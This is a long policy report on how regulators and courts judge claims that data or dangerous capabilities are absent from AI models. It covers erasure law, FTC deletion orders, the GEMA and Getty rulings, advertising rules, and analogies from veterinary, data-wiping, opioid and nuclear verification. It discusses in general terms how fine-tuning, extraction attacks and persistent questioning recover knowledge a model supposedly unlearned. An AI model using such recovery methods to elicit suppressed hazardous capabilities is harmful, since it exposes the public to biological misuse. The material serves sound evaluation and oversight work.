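Whether a developer may refuse a request depends on how sensitive the data is and how much the remedy would cost. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks to be removed from a language model that correctly describes what public figures do. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse. In another example, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a private person's claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person hadn't objected to being in the training data.

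No authority is publicly known to have accepted unlearning without full retraining as a way to fulfil an erasure request. The CNIL calls it a promising field of research but doesn't include it in its two main techniques, though it warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse. The EDPB mentions unlearning only among optional extra safeguards, where people could report that a model had repeated their data and the developer could then assess whether unlearning would help. Elsewhere, its opinion refers to techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", which fairly describes the published results.

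That caution could change for small models, where a developer can prove certified removal of a single record. Such a proof suits Article 17 requests well, because each request concerns one person and the developer can often list that person's records. A developer who wants to rely on unlearning for a large language model would have to provide its own evidence, such as the results of running the same extraction attacks on the treated model and on one trained without the person's data.

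### From personal data to dangerous capabilities

A safety regulator could borrow several parts of this regime. Under Article 5(2), a company that can't prove its claim is in breach even if the claim is true, so it gains nothing by avoiding tests. If the same rule applied to virology, Corvane's rival that never ran a fine-tuning test couldn't use its ignorance as a defense. The opinion's requirement to consider direct access to the model would rule out claims based on a chatbot's refusals. The CNIL's advice to repeat the analysis as attacks improve also applies to recovery tests.

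In data protection, "means reasonably likely to be used" covers only what a person could realistically and lawfully do to identify someone. A safety regulator would have to count illegal means too, because a licence that forbids fine-tuning won't deter someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The regulator would also have to set the attacker's assumed budget according to the harm, which could be far greater than the exposure of one person's records.

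Proportionality would also transfer badly to claims that a model lacks a capability. The CNIL can let a developer refuse a public figure's request because retraining would cost too much relative to that person's modest interest. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the cost of retraining would be a poor reason to leave the knowledge in an open-weight release.

GDPR claims and capability claims also differ in what would refute them. The EDPB counts inaccurate statements that a model infers about someone as personal data, and a person wrongly described as a criminal has good reason to complain. A false recipe for a virus is useless to an attacker, so a capability test has to check whether the answers work. Deleting every record of an insurance settlement also usually removes the only sources of that information, which isn't true of deleting records about a virus.

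People whose data a model reveals can also discover this and complain, as the man in the CNIL's insurance example did. There is no such person for virus V, and a user who finds that a model can explain how to grow it may not want to tell the developer. A regulator that waited for complaints, as data protection authorities often do, would therefore probably hear of the failure too late.

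## Court rulings and deletion orders about trained models

European data protection authorities can order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made several companies destroy models since 2021. The FTC's orders are based on how a model was made, so nobody has to establish what it still contains.

### Three orders to destroy models

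Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company said it would apply facial recognition only if users chose it, but it was on by default for most users, and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it didn't delete any until at least October 2019. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop facial recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses.

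The second case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), which had collected their data without proper parental consent. In the third, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts; numerical descriptions of faces made without consent; every model developed with users' biometric data | 30 days for the photos and videos, 90 for the rest | Sworn statements, records, later inspection |
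| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Children's data collected without proper consent; every model developed with data from children in the Kurbo programme | 90 days for the models | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images collected through its facial recognition system; algorithms and other products developed from them | None given in the FTC's announcement | Yearly certification by the chief executive that the company is following the order |

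The Kurbo deadline and definition come from the settlement, as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). According to the FTC, a federal court approved that settlement on 3 March 2022. The FTC announced that Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete their copies.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to confirm each deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. If another law required the company to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping and why, then swear to the deletion within 30 days after that requirement ended. It also had to keep all records needed to show compliance and file a sworn report after a year. With ten days' notice, the FTC could demand more sworn reports and records. It could also interview employees who agreed to talk and send investigators posing as customers.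 MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* adds that the FTC promised to publish the one-year report.

These terms don't require anyone to test a model. The FTC needs to know which models used the data and whether the files still exist, and a company can establish both from its records. A sworn statement can still be wrong, because a company with poor training records may not know which models used the photos, and an employee may have kept a copy of the weights.

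The order applies to any model developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data. Everalbum therefore couldn't keep a model by showing that most of its training images were public, or by removing the users' influence from the weights, however completely, because the model would still have been developed in part with their photos. Only a model trained without the photos would clearly fall outside the definition, so the FTC never had to decide how much removal is enough.

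Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, defended going this far by arguing that violators should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits" (quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021). Her argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could extract a photo from the model.

Full deletion is a reasonable remedy for a face-matching model that a company can rebuild in weeks, but it would be drastic for a leading language model if the unlawful data was a tiny share of the training text. The developer of such a language model would have a good argument for a narrower remedy. It would then have to prove partial removal, which no one has to do under the FTC's definition.

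### Deletion remedies since 2025

The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion in cases about trained models. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. OkCupid had given users' photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying the same day that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained open. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in June it required an education company to delete unnecessary records after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students.

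Clarifai deleted the OkCupid material anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, some 3 million photos. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them.

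Clarifai's statement about the models is weaker evidence than Everalbum's would have been, because Clarifai made it to a politician's office rather than under an order with record-keeping and inspection. The phrase "any models" doesn't specify how many models there were, or whether there were any. The statement also came twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, so the company had plenty of time to profit from them. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of any wrongdoing, which may explain why the agency asked for so little.

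### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

In copyright cases, courts have had to decide what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data of the two models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but denied that the models contained them.

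GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as "What are the words of [song title]?" and "Please give me the first verse too". ChatGPT returned recognisable versions of the lyrics, with some changes, without using web search.

GEMA had the burden of proof. It argued that the court should presume storage when a system takes in a text and later outputs it, especially as only OpenAI could see inside the model. OpenAI replied that experience supports no such presumption. German civil courts may decide questions of fact by weighing all the evidence, and comparing the lyrics with the answers convinced the judges without any presumption.

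OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its questions repeatedly and by setting up some of the chatbots as "experts" in song lyrics. To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a puzzle of 13 small tasks, including giving the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court found this helped GEMA's case, because GEMA's questions were nothing like the puzzle.

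The court was right about that. Unlike the puzzle, which supplied the words one by one, GEMA supplied little more than a title. Telling a chatbot that it is an expert may make it more likely to recite a song, but can't supply the words. One long match is enough to show that a lyric is in the model. Repeated attempts would matter if the question were how often ChatGPT outputs lyrics.

The court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. If a model that had never seen a song had a 50% chance of guessing each next word, it would get 30 words in a row right about once in a billion attempts. This reasoning applies only to long passages.

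OpenAI's other main argument, which resembled the Hamburg data protection authority's, was that a model holds only patterns learned from all its training data, and that nobody can point to a set of numbers that represents one song. The court held that identifying such a set was unnecessary. EU law protects authors against copying "in any manner or form", and German courts ask whether something physically fixes a work so that people can perceive it, with technical help if necessary. An MP3 file counts as a copy although it discards part of the recording, and some image files scatter the information about a picture. The court found it sufficient that the model could generate text that recognisably reproduced the lyrics.

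The court ruled that an EU exception for text and data mining didn't protect OpenAI, because the exception covers copies made while preparing training data but not copies that remain in the model afterwards.

OpenAI also told the court that it couldn't entirely stop its models from generating training data, because it can't undo training or, according to current research, make a model "unlearn" particular content. A developer has an interest in saying this when a court might order it to remove nine songs, and in saying the opposite to a safety regulator. But the argument is consistent with most experiments on language models, and any developer that makes it in court will find it hard to advertise successful unlearning later.

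The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models or show them in answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. An output filter could satisfy only the second part. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics, retrain, obtain a licence or stop using the models in Germany to satisfy the first. OpenAI warned that it might have to stop offering its service there. The court didn't specify what evidence would show that a lyric had been removed, and the model's refusal to recite it wouldn't be enough.

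GEMA can enforce the two bans before the judgment is final if it provides €200,000 in security for each. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary of the case, lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Stability accepted that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites in training.

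Getty dropped its two most obvious copyright claims during the trial. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, where the British copyright statute applies. It dropped the claim about particular generated images partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. Under British law, an imported article can count as one if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed because training a model involves copying photographs. It had to prove this on the balance of probabilities, or more likely than not. Unlike GEMA, Getty didn't argue that the finished weights contained or stored its works.

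Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a set of weights, but held that an infringing copy must still be a copy. According to the expert evidence, training on the photographs had changed the weights, but the finished model stored only patterns and features learned from the photographs. Getty relied on an older case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy while it briefly held copied data. The judge distinguished that case because the model had never contained a copy, even briefly.

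Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images with watermarks resembling Getty's or iStock's. The claim failed for later versions because Getty hadn't shown that any real user in the United Kingdom had produced such a watermark with them. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

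### Why the results differ

The two rulings differ mostly because the claimants set out to prove different things. GEMA showed the Munich court its nine lyrics beside nine sets of answers from the model. Getty didn't argue that the weights stored any photograph, so the English judge had no reason to decide whether a model that can reproduce a particular work also contains it. If GEMA had only described how training works, it would probably have lost on this point too.

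The models also differ in how often works repeat in their training data. A popular lyric appears on many websites, while most stock photographs appear far less often. The Munich court noted that such repetition is a suspected cause of memorisation. But image models also memorise some pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 images that appeared especially often in Stable Diffusion's training data and extracted about 100 near-copies. So a developer can't cite the Getty ruling as proof that image models store none of their training data.

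The two courts disagree partly on the law. The Munich court treated the ability to generate a recognisable text as a form of storage, a broad view that the wording of EU law encourages. The English judge looked for a copy in the model itself and described the weights as the product of learning. Given the same evidence of memorised works, the courts might still disagree, though less than the headlines suggested.

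The courts also treat foreign training differently. Getty abandoned its training claim because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against the maker of a music generator, and its order, in LG München I (2026), expressly forbids copying the songs in the United States to train such a model. A claimant who can sue over the training itself has less need to prove what remains in the model's weights.

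Neither ruling provides a ready-made test for a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Copyright protects the wording of a text, so a model that explained a virology paper accurately in its own words might contain no copy of the paper and still have that knowledge.

### Advertising that a model has forgotten something

In the United States, the FTC's advertising rules apply to a company that tells customers its model has "forgotten" a subject, even if the company never faces a copyright claim or a deletion order. Under a 1984 policy statement, a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, for example by saying "laboratory tests show", the company must have at least that level of proof. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is needed by considering the type of product and claim,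 the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect.

The rule also covers what companies say about data. In guidance on the Everalbum case, the FTC told companies to "face up to their obligation to substantiate their claims" about facial recognition and other information collection practices.

In April 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general text found 53% accuracy, little better than chance, because the company had built the tool to classify academic writing. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and send the FTC compliance reports.

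It is easy to make the same mistake with claims of forgetting, since a test on one kind of material can't support a claim about every kind. Corvane, the invented developer, tested its model with 600 four-option questions in English. Ordinary customers would probably take "Corvane-7 has forgotten virus V" to mean that the knowledge is gone, not that the model does badly on that test. The table lists several versions of the claim and what Corvane would need before publishing each one.

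| Advertisement | Basis needed beforehand | Could Corvane publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Corvane-7 has forgotten virus V" | Recovery tests in several formats, compared with a model that never learned the subject | No: six hours of fine-tuning raised the score from 27% to 61%, and it has no such comparison |
| "Corvane-7 can't help anyone grow virus V" | The same, plus tests with papers and web search available | No |
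| "Corvane-7 scored 27% on our 600-question test, where guessing gives 25%" | The test records | Yes, if it also discloses the fine-tuning result |
| "Our chatbot blocks questions about virus V" | Block rates under persistent attack, with the filter as customers get it | Not yet: it has published no such test |

The rule is stricter than the "reasonable inquiry" that US contractors make about banned telecoms equipment, because a company can't defend itself by saying it never ran a test. A company that advertises a claim without evidence breaks the rule, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

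It is less clear how much evidence is enough. Experts disagree about the meaning of "unlearning", and a developer could argue that, when it published the claim, the field expected only a standard benchmark. That defence has become weak for dangerous knowledge, because researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that such benchmarks failed to detect and a false claim could do great harm. The defence would be stronger where a false claim would do less harm, such as a claim that a children's chatbot has unlearned swear words.

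The FTC has kept bringing deception cases while retreating from other limits on AI. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* describes how the agency withdrew an order against an AI writing tool, where it had objected to what customers might do with the tool rather than to false claims about it. DLA Piper (2026) counts three cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, including Workado. In another, the FTC alleged that Growth Cave said its software would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up an online course, when users had to upload material by hand. Under orders that the FTC (2026) finalised in August, Cox Media Group and two other firms must pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they made false claims about an AI marketing service.

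The FTC can demand documents and testimony from companies it investigates. If it treats a developer's statements about its safeguards as advertising, it can ask what evidence the developer had when making them.

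## Standards for proving absence in other regulated fields

The FTC relies partly on experts in the field to decide how much evidence an advertising claim needs, and experts on language models haven't agreed on an amount. Officials who deal with cattle disease, discarded hard drives, opioid tablets and uranium have had much longer to set standards for claims of absence and to learn where those standards fail.

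### Disease in a herd

A country that wants to export cattle may have to show that they are free of a certain disease. Its vets can't test every animal, so they test a sample. The number of animals they need is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p·Se)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and C is the confidence officials want. The design prevalence, p, is the smallest share of infected animals the survey must be able to detect. Se is the test's sensitivity, the share of infected animals that test positive.

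An animal picked at random has a chance p of being infected, and an infected animal has a chance Se of testing positive. Each test therefore finds a case with probability p·Se, and the chance that none of n tests finds a case is (1 − p·Se)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the formula.

For 95% confidence, 1% prevalence and a perfect test, the required sample size is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the vets need to test 299 animals. If the test detects only half of the infected animals, they need 598. This calculation is the 3/n rule solved for n and adjusted for the test's sensitivity.

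The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets international standards for trade in animals. Its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2011) defines confidence as the probability that surveillance would detect an infection if the population had it, which differs from the probability that the country is free of the disease. If officials thought beforehand that infection at the 1% level was as likely as not, a survey with 95% confidence that found no infection would make them about 95% sure that the country is free of it. If they had thought infection 90% likely, because every neighbouring country had the disease, the same result would leave them only 69% sure. By the same reasoning, a developer that trained its model on virology papers needs more clean tests than one that filtered them out.

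The formula also assumes that infected animals are spread evenly, which they rarely are. WOAH's *Animal health surveillance* (2022) tells countries to allow for clustering when they design and analyse a survey. Suppose 1% of a country's cattle are infected, all in 2% of the herds, where half the animals have the disease. Vets who test 300 animals, 30 from each of ten herds, have only an 18% chance of visiting an infected herd. They would have to visit 149 herds to raise that chance to 95%. AI testers who reword a few question templates many times have the same problem.

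A country gathers its own evidence that it is free of a disease. For a short list of diseases, it can submit this evidence to WOAH for official recognition, and must then reconfirm its status every year (WOAH, 2026). For diseases of fish and other aquatic animals, national authorities can declare freedom themselves by one of WOAH's four routes. A country may count as historically free of African swine fever without testing for the virus if it meets certain general conditions and follows WOAH's rules on importing pigs and pig products. Historical freedom, which depends on controlling what enters the country, is the closest equivalent to a developer's claim that it never taught a model a subject.

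A country can lose its official disease-free status after a single outbreak. Germany had been free of foot-and-mouth disease since 1988 when vets found it in a herd of water buffalo near Berlin in January 2025. The country lost its free status, and several others stopped importing its animals and meat, although the disease never spread beyond that herd. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) restored the status for most of Germany in March. Nothing suggests that the earlier status was wrong, because the virus came from outside the country. Similarly, a model that truly lacks knowledge of a subject can gain that knowledge when a customer fine-tunes it.

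Random sampling is better suited to detecting disease in a herd than to showing that an attacker can't elicit a capability from an AI model. Vets who test randomly chosen animals have a fair chance of including an infected one, because which animals are infected doesn't depend on which ones are tested. An attacker deliberately searches for a question that elicits the capability, and a random sample of questions may miss it.

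There is also a biological reason for accepting a threshold such as 1%. A contagious disease seldom stays at a very low level for long, because it usually either dies out or spreads enough for a later survey to find it. But if a model gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000, that rate won't grow on its own to a level that a later test would catch. The first attacker to find such a question can also post it online for others.

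For testers of AI models, the most useful part of the formula is Se, the test's sensitivity, which laboratories measure on animals they know to be infected. The equivalent in AI testing is the positive-control success rate. Few AI developers publish this rate, so readers can't apply the formula to their negative results.

### Data on a discarded drive

Many organisations wipe old disks according to Special Publication 800-88, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Revision 2, replaced the 2014 one in September 2025. The notice announcing this revision, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Anyone who claims to have wiped a drive therefore has to specify how much effort they assume an attacker would make.

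Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, set out three grades in the July draft of the revision:

- *Clear* protects against simple recovery by someone using the drive in the ordinary way. The owner typically overwrites everything that a user can reach.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, such as a government might have, but may leave the drive usable.
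- *Destroy* gives the same protection and leaves the drive unusable, for example by melting it.

The owner chooses a grade based on how sensitive the data is. For moderately confidential data, the owner may only clear the drive and accept that someone with time and skill could recover some of the data.

Clearing a drive can leave sensitive data behind because the user may not be able to see all of its storage. In one of the draft's examples, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of storage, but the user can see only 900. User data may sit anywhere in the full 1,024, so overwriting the visible part can miss some of it. Similarly, a tester who can only ask a model questions cannot see everything in its weights.

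Cryptographic erasure is a purging technique in which the drive encrypts everything it stores and the owner later erases the key. Erasing the key takes a fraction of a second and leaves only scrambled data on the drive. The technique isn't suitable if the drive held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, or if a copy of the key may survive in a backup.

Cryptographic erasure destroys the encryption key but leaves the encrypted data on the drive, so it might look like suppression under the definitions used for language models. NIST can accept it as erasure because cryptographers can estimate how much work it would take to break the encryption. Published methods for removing knowledge from a language model also tend to leave it in the weights, but nobody can calculate the minimum work needed to recover it.

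Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer wiping a whole device to wiping part of it, because data from the part to be wiped may have spilled into the rest. Removing one subject from a model is always a partial erasure, so the same concern applies.

After wiping a drive, staff verify that the tool finished without errors, then validate the result by judging whether it protects data as sensitive as the drive held. A shredder may run perfectly and still leave pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows. A demagnetising machine may run without errors on a solid-state drive and leave the data intact, because these drives don't store data magnetically.

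Staff don't have to read samples of the drive's contents afterwards unless their organisation requires it. As with the FTC's orders to delete models, the evidence mostly concerns the procedure. This is reasonable for drives because engineers know what each technique does to each type of storage. Nobody knows as well what a removal method does to a new language model, so a developer can't rely on a record that the procedure ran.

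The owner should then complete a certificate, though it may skip this for data of very low confidentiality. The certificate records the drive's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, how staff verified the result, and who signed for it and when. Few claims that a model has unlearned something are documented in as much detail.

A certificate that a drive has been wiped covers only that drive, so it can't reveal other drives that nobody brought in for wiping. In 2022 Morgan Stanley's brokerage business agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $35 million, partly because it had hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, even though the company had no experience of destroying data. Some turned up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them.

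NIST's advice on methods has also changed as storage technology has. People used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard now advise against this because it adds very little protection. They also advise against relying on shredding for anything but the least sensitive data, since a small fragment of a modern drive can hold so much. Revision 2 removes most instructions for particular techniques and refers readers to separate technical standards such as IEEE 2883. An AI regulator could similarly set the assumed level of attacker effort in the rule and leave the list of recovery attacks to a standard that engineers can update more often.

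### Tablets that are hard to crush

People who abuse slow-release opioid tablets often crush them and snort or inject the drug to get the whole dose at once. Some manufacturers therefore make tablets that resist crushing or turn to gel when someone tries to dissolve them. Others add a second drug that blocks the opioid's effect if someone tampers with the tablet. As with the export rules on disabled cameras and encryption, much depends on how easily a customer can undo the manufacturer's work.

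*Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) sets out the evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects before a manufacturer describes an opioid's abuse-deterrent properties on its label. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the FDA uses it to judge proposed labels. The manufacturer carries out the studies that provide this evidence.

A company testing whether its opioid tablet resists abuse starts by trying to defeat the tablet's protections in the laboratory. Technicians work on the version that will go on sale, first with household tools such as spoons and coffee grinders and then with more sophisticated methods. They may ask people who abuse opioids how they would defeat the protections. They also compare the tablet with similar products and measure the "degree of effort" needed to defeat it. They can stop testing once they have succeeded.

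Next, the manufacturer measures how quickly the drug reaches the blood from whole and tampered tablets. It then gives the tampered tablet to people who use opioids recreationally. In the preferred design, each volunteer takes this tablet, an ordinary opioid and a placebo in random order, without knowing which is which. The volunteers rate how much they like the effect from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. If L is the average peak score, the study has to show that

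L(ordinary) − L(placebo) > m

L(ordinary) − L(deterrent) > d × (L(ordinary) − 50)

The margin m is at least 15 points, and the manufacturer chooses d, a fraction between 0 and 1, before the study. Suppose the ordinary drug scores 85, the placebo 52 and the deterrent tablet 62, with d set at 0.4. The ordinary drug scores 33 points more than the placebo, well above 15, and 23 points more than the deterrent tablet, above the required 14. The tablet passes if the study is large enough to rule out chance.

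The first inequality is a positive control. If the volunteers couldn't tell the ordinary drug from a placebo, their low score for the new tablet wouldn't be evidence about the tablet. A test of whether virology knowledge has been removed from a model could work the same way. The model before removal would first have to help people clearly more than a placebo such as a web search.

The FDA also requires studies after the product goes on sale, to find out whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths fall. The studies need comparison products because policing, prescribing and the supply of street drugs change at the same time. The agency gives no number for a "meaningful" reduction because it expects the standard to change as products improve.

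The FDA says that "abuse-deterrent does not mean abuse-proof". The manufacturer of an abuse-deterrent tablet has to name on the label the kinds of abuse the tablet makes harder, and state that abuse is still possible. If people learn to defeat the technology, the FDA may require a new label. The manufacturer describes the laboratory tests of ways to defeat the tablet only in general terms, so that the label doesn't serve as instructions.

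A description in the same form from Corvane, the invented developer, would have been more informative to the public-health agency than the company's warranty: "Removal training is expected to make it harder to get help with virus V by asking direct questions. Getting such help is still possible, including by fine-tuning the model or giving it published papers."

OxyContin shows what follow-up can reveal. Purdue introduced a version that was harder to crush in 2010, and the FDA later required four studies of its effects. Advisers discussed the results over two days in September 2020, according to FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020). Awesome Capital's *FDA Panel* (2020) reports the votes of the 28 members:

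| Did the new tablet meaningfully reduce… | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| abuse by routes other than swallowing? | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| overdoses? | 1 | 26 | 1 |

Only two panel members thought the OxyContin reformulation had reduced overall abuse. Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reports that the FDA had told the panel that any effect on overdoses and any net benefit to public health were unclear.

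The reformulated OxyContin tablet probably did what the laboratory tests predicted, but people could still swallow it whole, which the FDA describes as the most common form of abuse. They could also switch drugs. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018 that heroin deaths rose more after the reformulation in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. The new tablet may still have prevented some overdoses, since researchers can't rerun the decade with the old one. But the evidence shows that making one product harder to abuse doesn't necessarily reduce the harm. Removing virology knowledge from one AI model may likewise achieve little if people can still get instructions for growing the virus from another.

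The panel voted ten years after the new tablet was launched. Developers replace leading AI models within months, so a regulator that copied the FDA's follow-up studies would need to finish them much faster.

### Uranium that nobody has declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to judge claims by governments that may be lying. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. This check can confirm that all the declared material is where it should be, but not that the state declared everything it has.

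During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared under its safeguards agreement. Iraq exploited this focus on declared material and worked in secret on enriching uranium for a weapon, some of it at a site the inspectors visited. The scale of the programme became clear only after the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an additional protocol, under which a state gives the agency more information and access to more places.

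Where a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can consider whether to reach what it calls the "broader conclusion". It uses the state's declarations, its own inspections and other information, such as satellite images. If it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has any undeclared material or activities, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

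The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared material, so the conclusion depends on how thoroughly it searched. Signing the required agreements isn't enough. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, but it reached this conclusion for only 75. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material. A year later the number was still 75, with evaluations continuing for 63 others, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026).

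Some states with little or no nuclear material have an old form of agreement with the IAEA that excuses them from giving an initial report of what they hold. The agency warns that in those cases its ability to draw a credible annual conclusion is "significantly affected".

A broader conclusion from the International Atomic Energy Agency covers one year. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna told the agency's board in June 2026 that Japan had received one every year since 2004. Inspectors still have to evaluate the country again each year.

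In June 2026 the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told its board that the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran for a year (IAEA, 2026). Iran had written in February that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency didn't treat the missing access as proof that Iran had built a weapon, but it has said that it can't give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps to resolve the outstanding questions.

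An AI regulator could treat a refusal of access in the same way. A developer may have a good reason to keep outside testers away from its weights, such as the risk of theft, so the regulator needn't accuse it of lying. But without that access, the regulator shouldn't confirm that the model lacks a capability.

### The four standards compared

| | Animal disease | Data storage | Opioid tablets | Nuclear material |
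|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Infection below a set level, such as 1%, with a stated confidence | Recovery infeasible at a chosen level of effort | A "meaningful" reduction in named kinds of abuse | No sign of diverted or undeclared material |
| Adversary assumed | None | Anyone from an ordinary user to a government laboratory | People who tamper with tablets | A government hiding a weapons programme |
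| Independence of the tester | Low: the country's own vets, with WOAH reviewing some claims | Low: the owner or its contractor | Low: the manufacturer, with the FDA reviewing its studies | High: international inspectors, though they need the state's cooperation |
| Duration | Until an outbreak or a missed renewal | No end date | Until the FDA requires a new label | One year |
| Duty to look again | Continuing surveillance | None once the drive has gone | Studies after sale | A new evaluation every year |

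Testers are most independent in the nuclear case, where the party making the claim is also the suspected adversary. The FDA mostly worries about people who tamper with tablets, so it lets manufacturers run the studies but asks them to fix important choices in advance and submit plans for their formal follow-up studies. An AI developer that claims to have removed a capability is somewhere between a government and a drug company, because the attacker is usually an outsider but the developer gains from a weak test. If the developer runs the recovery tests itself, a regulator should at least approve the attacks, the budget and the pass mark beforehand.

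Open-weight models fit the last two rows badly. A released model, like a discarded drive, has left its owner's control, but its developer can't be as sure that a capability is gone as someone who has melted a disk can be that the data is gone. WOAH and the IAEA can't be that sure either, so they keep checking and can withhold a status they have granted. A regulator could do the same for a model that runs on the developer's servers, and order the developer to switch it off. For an open-weight model, withdrawing approval might only stop new customers from choosing it.
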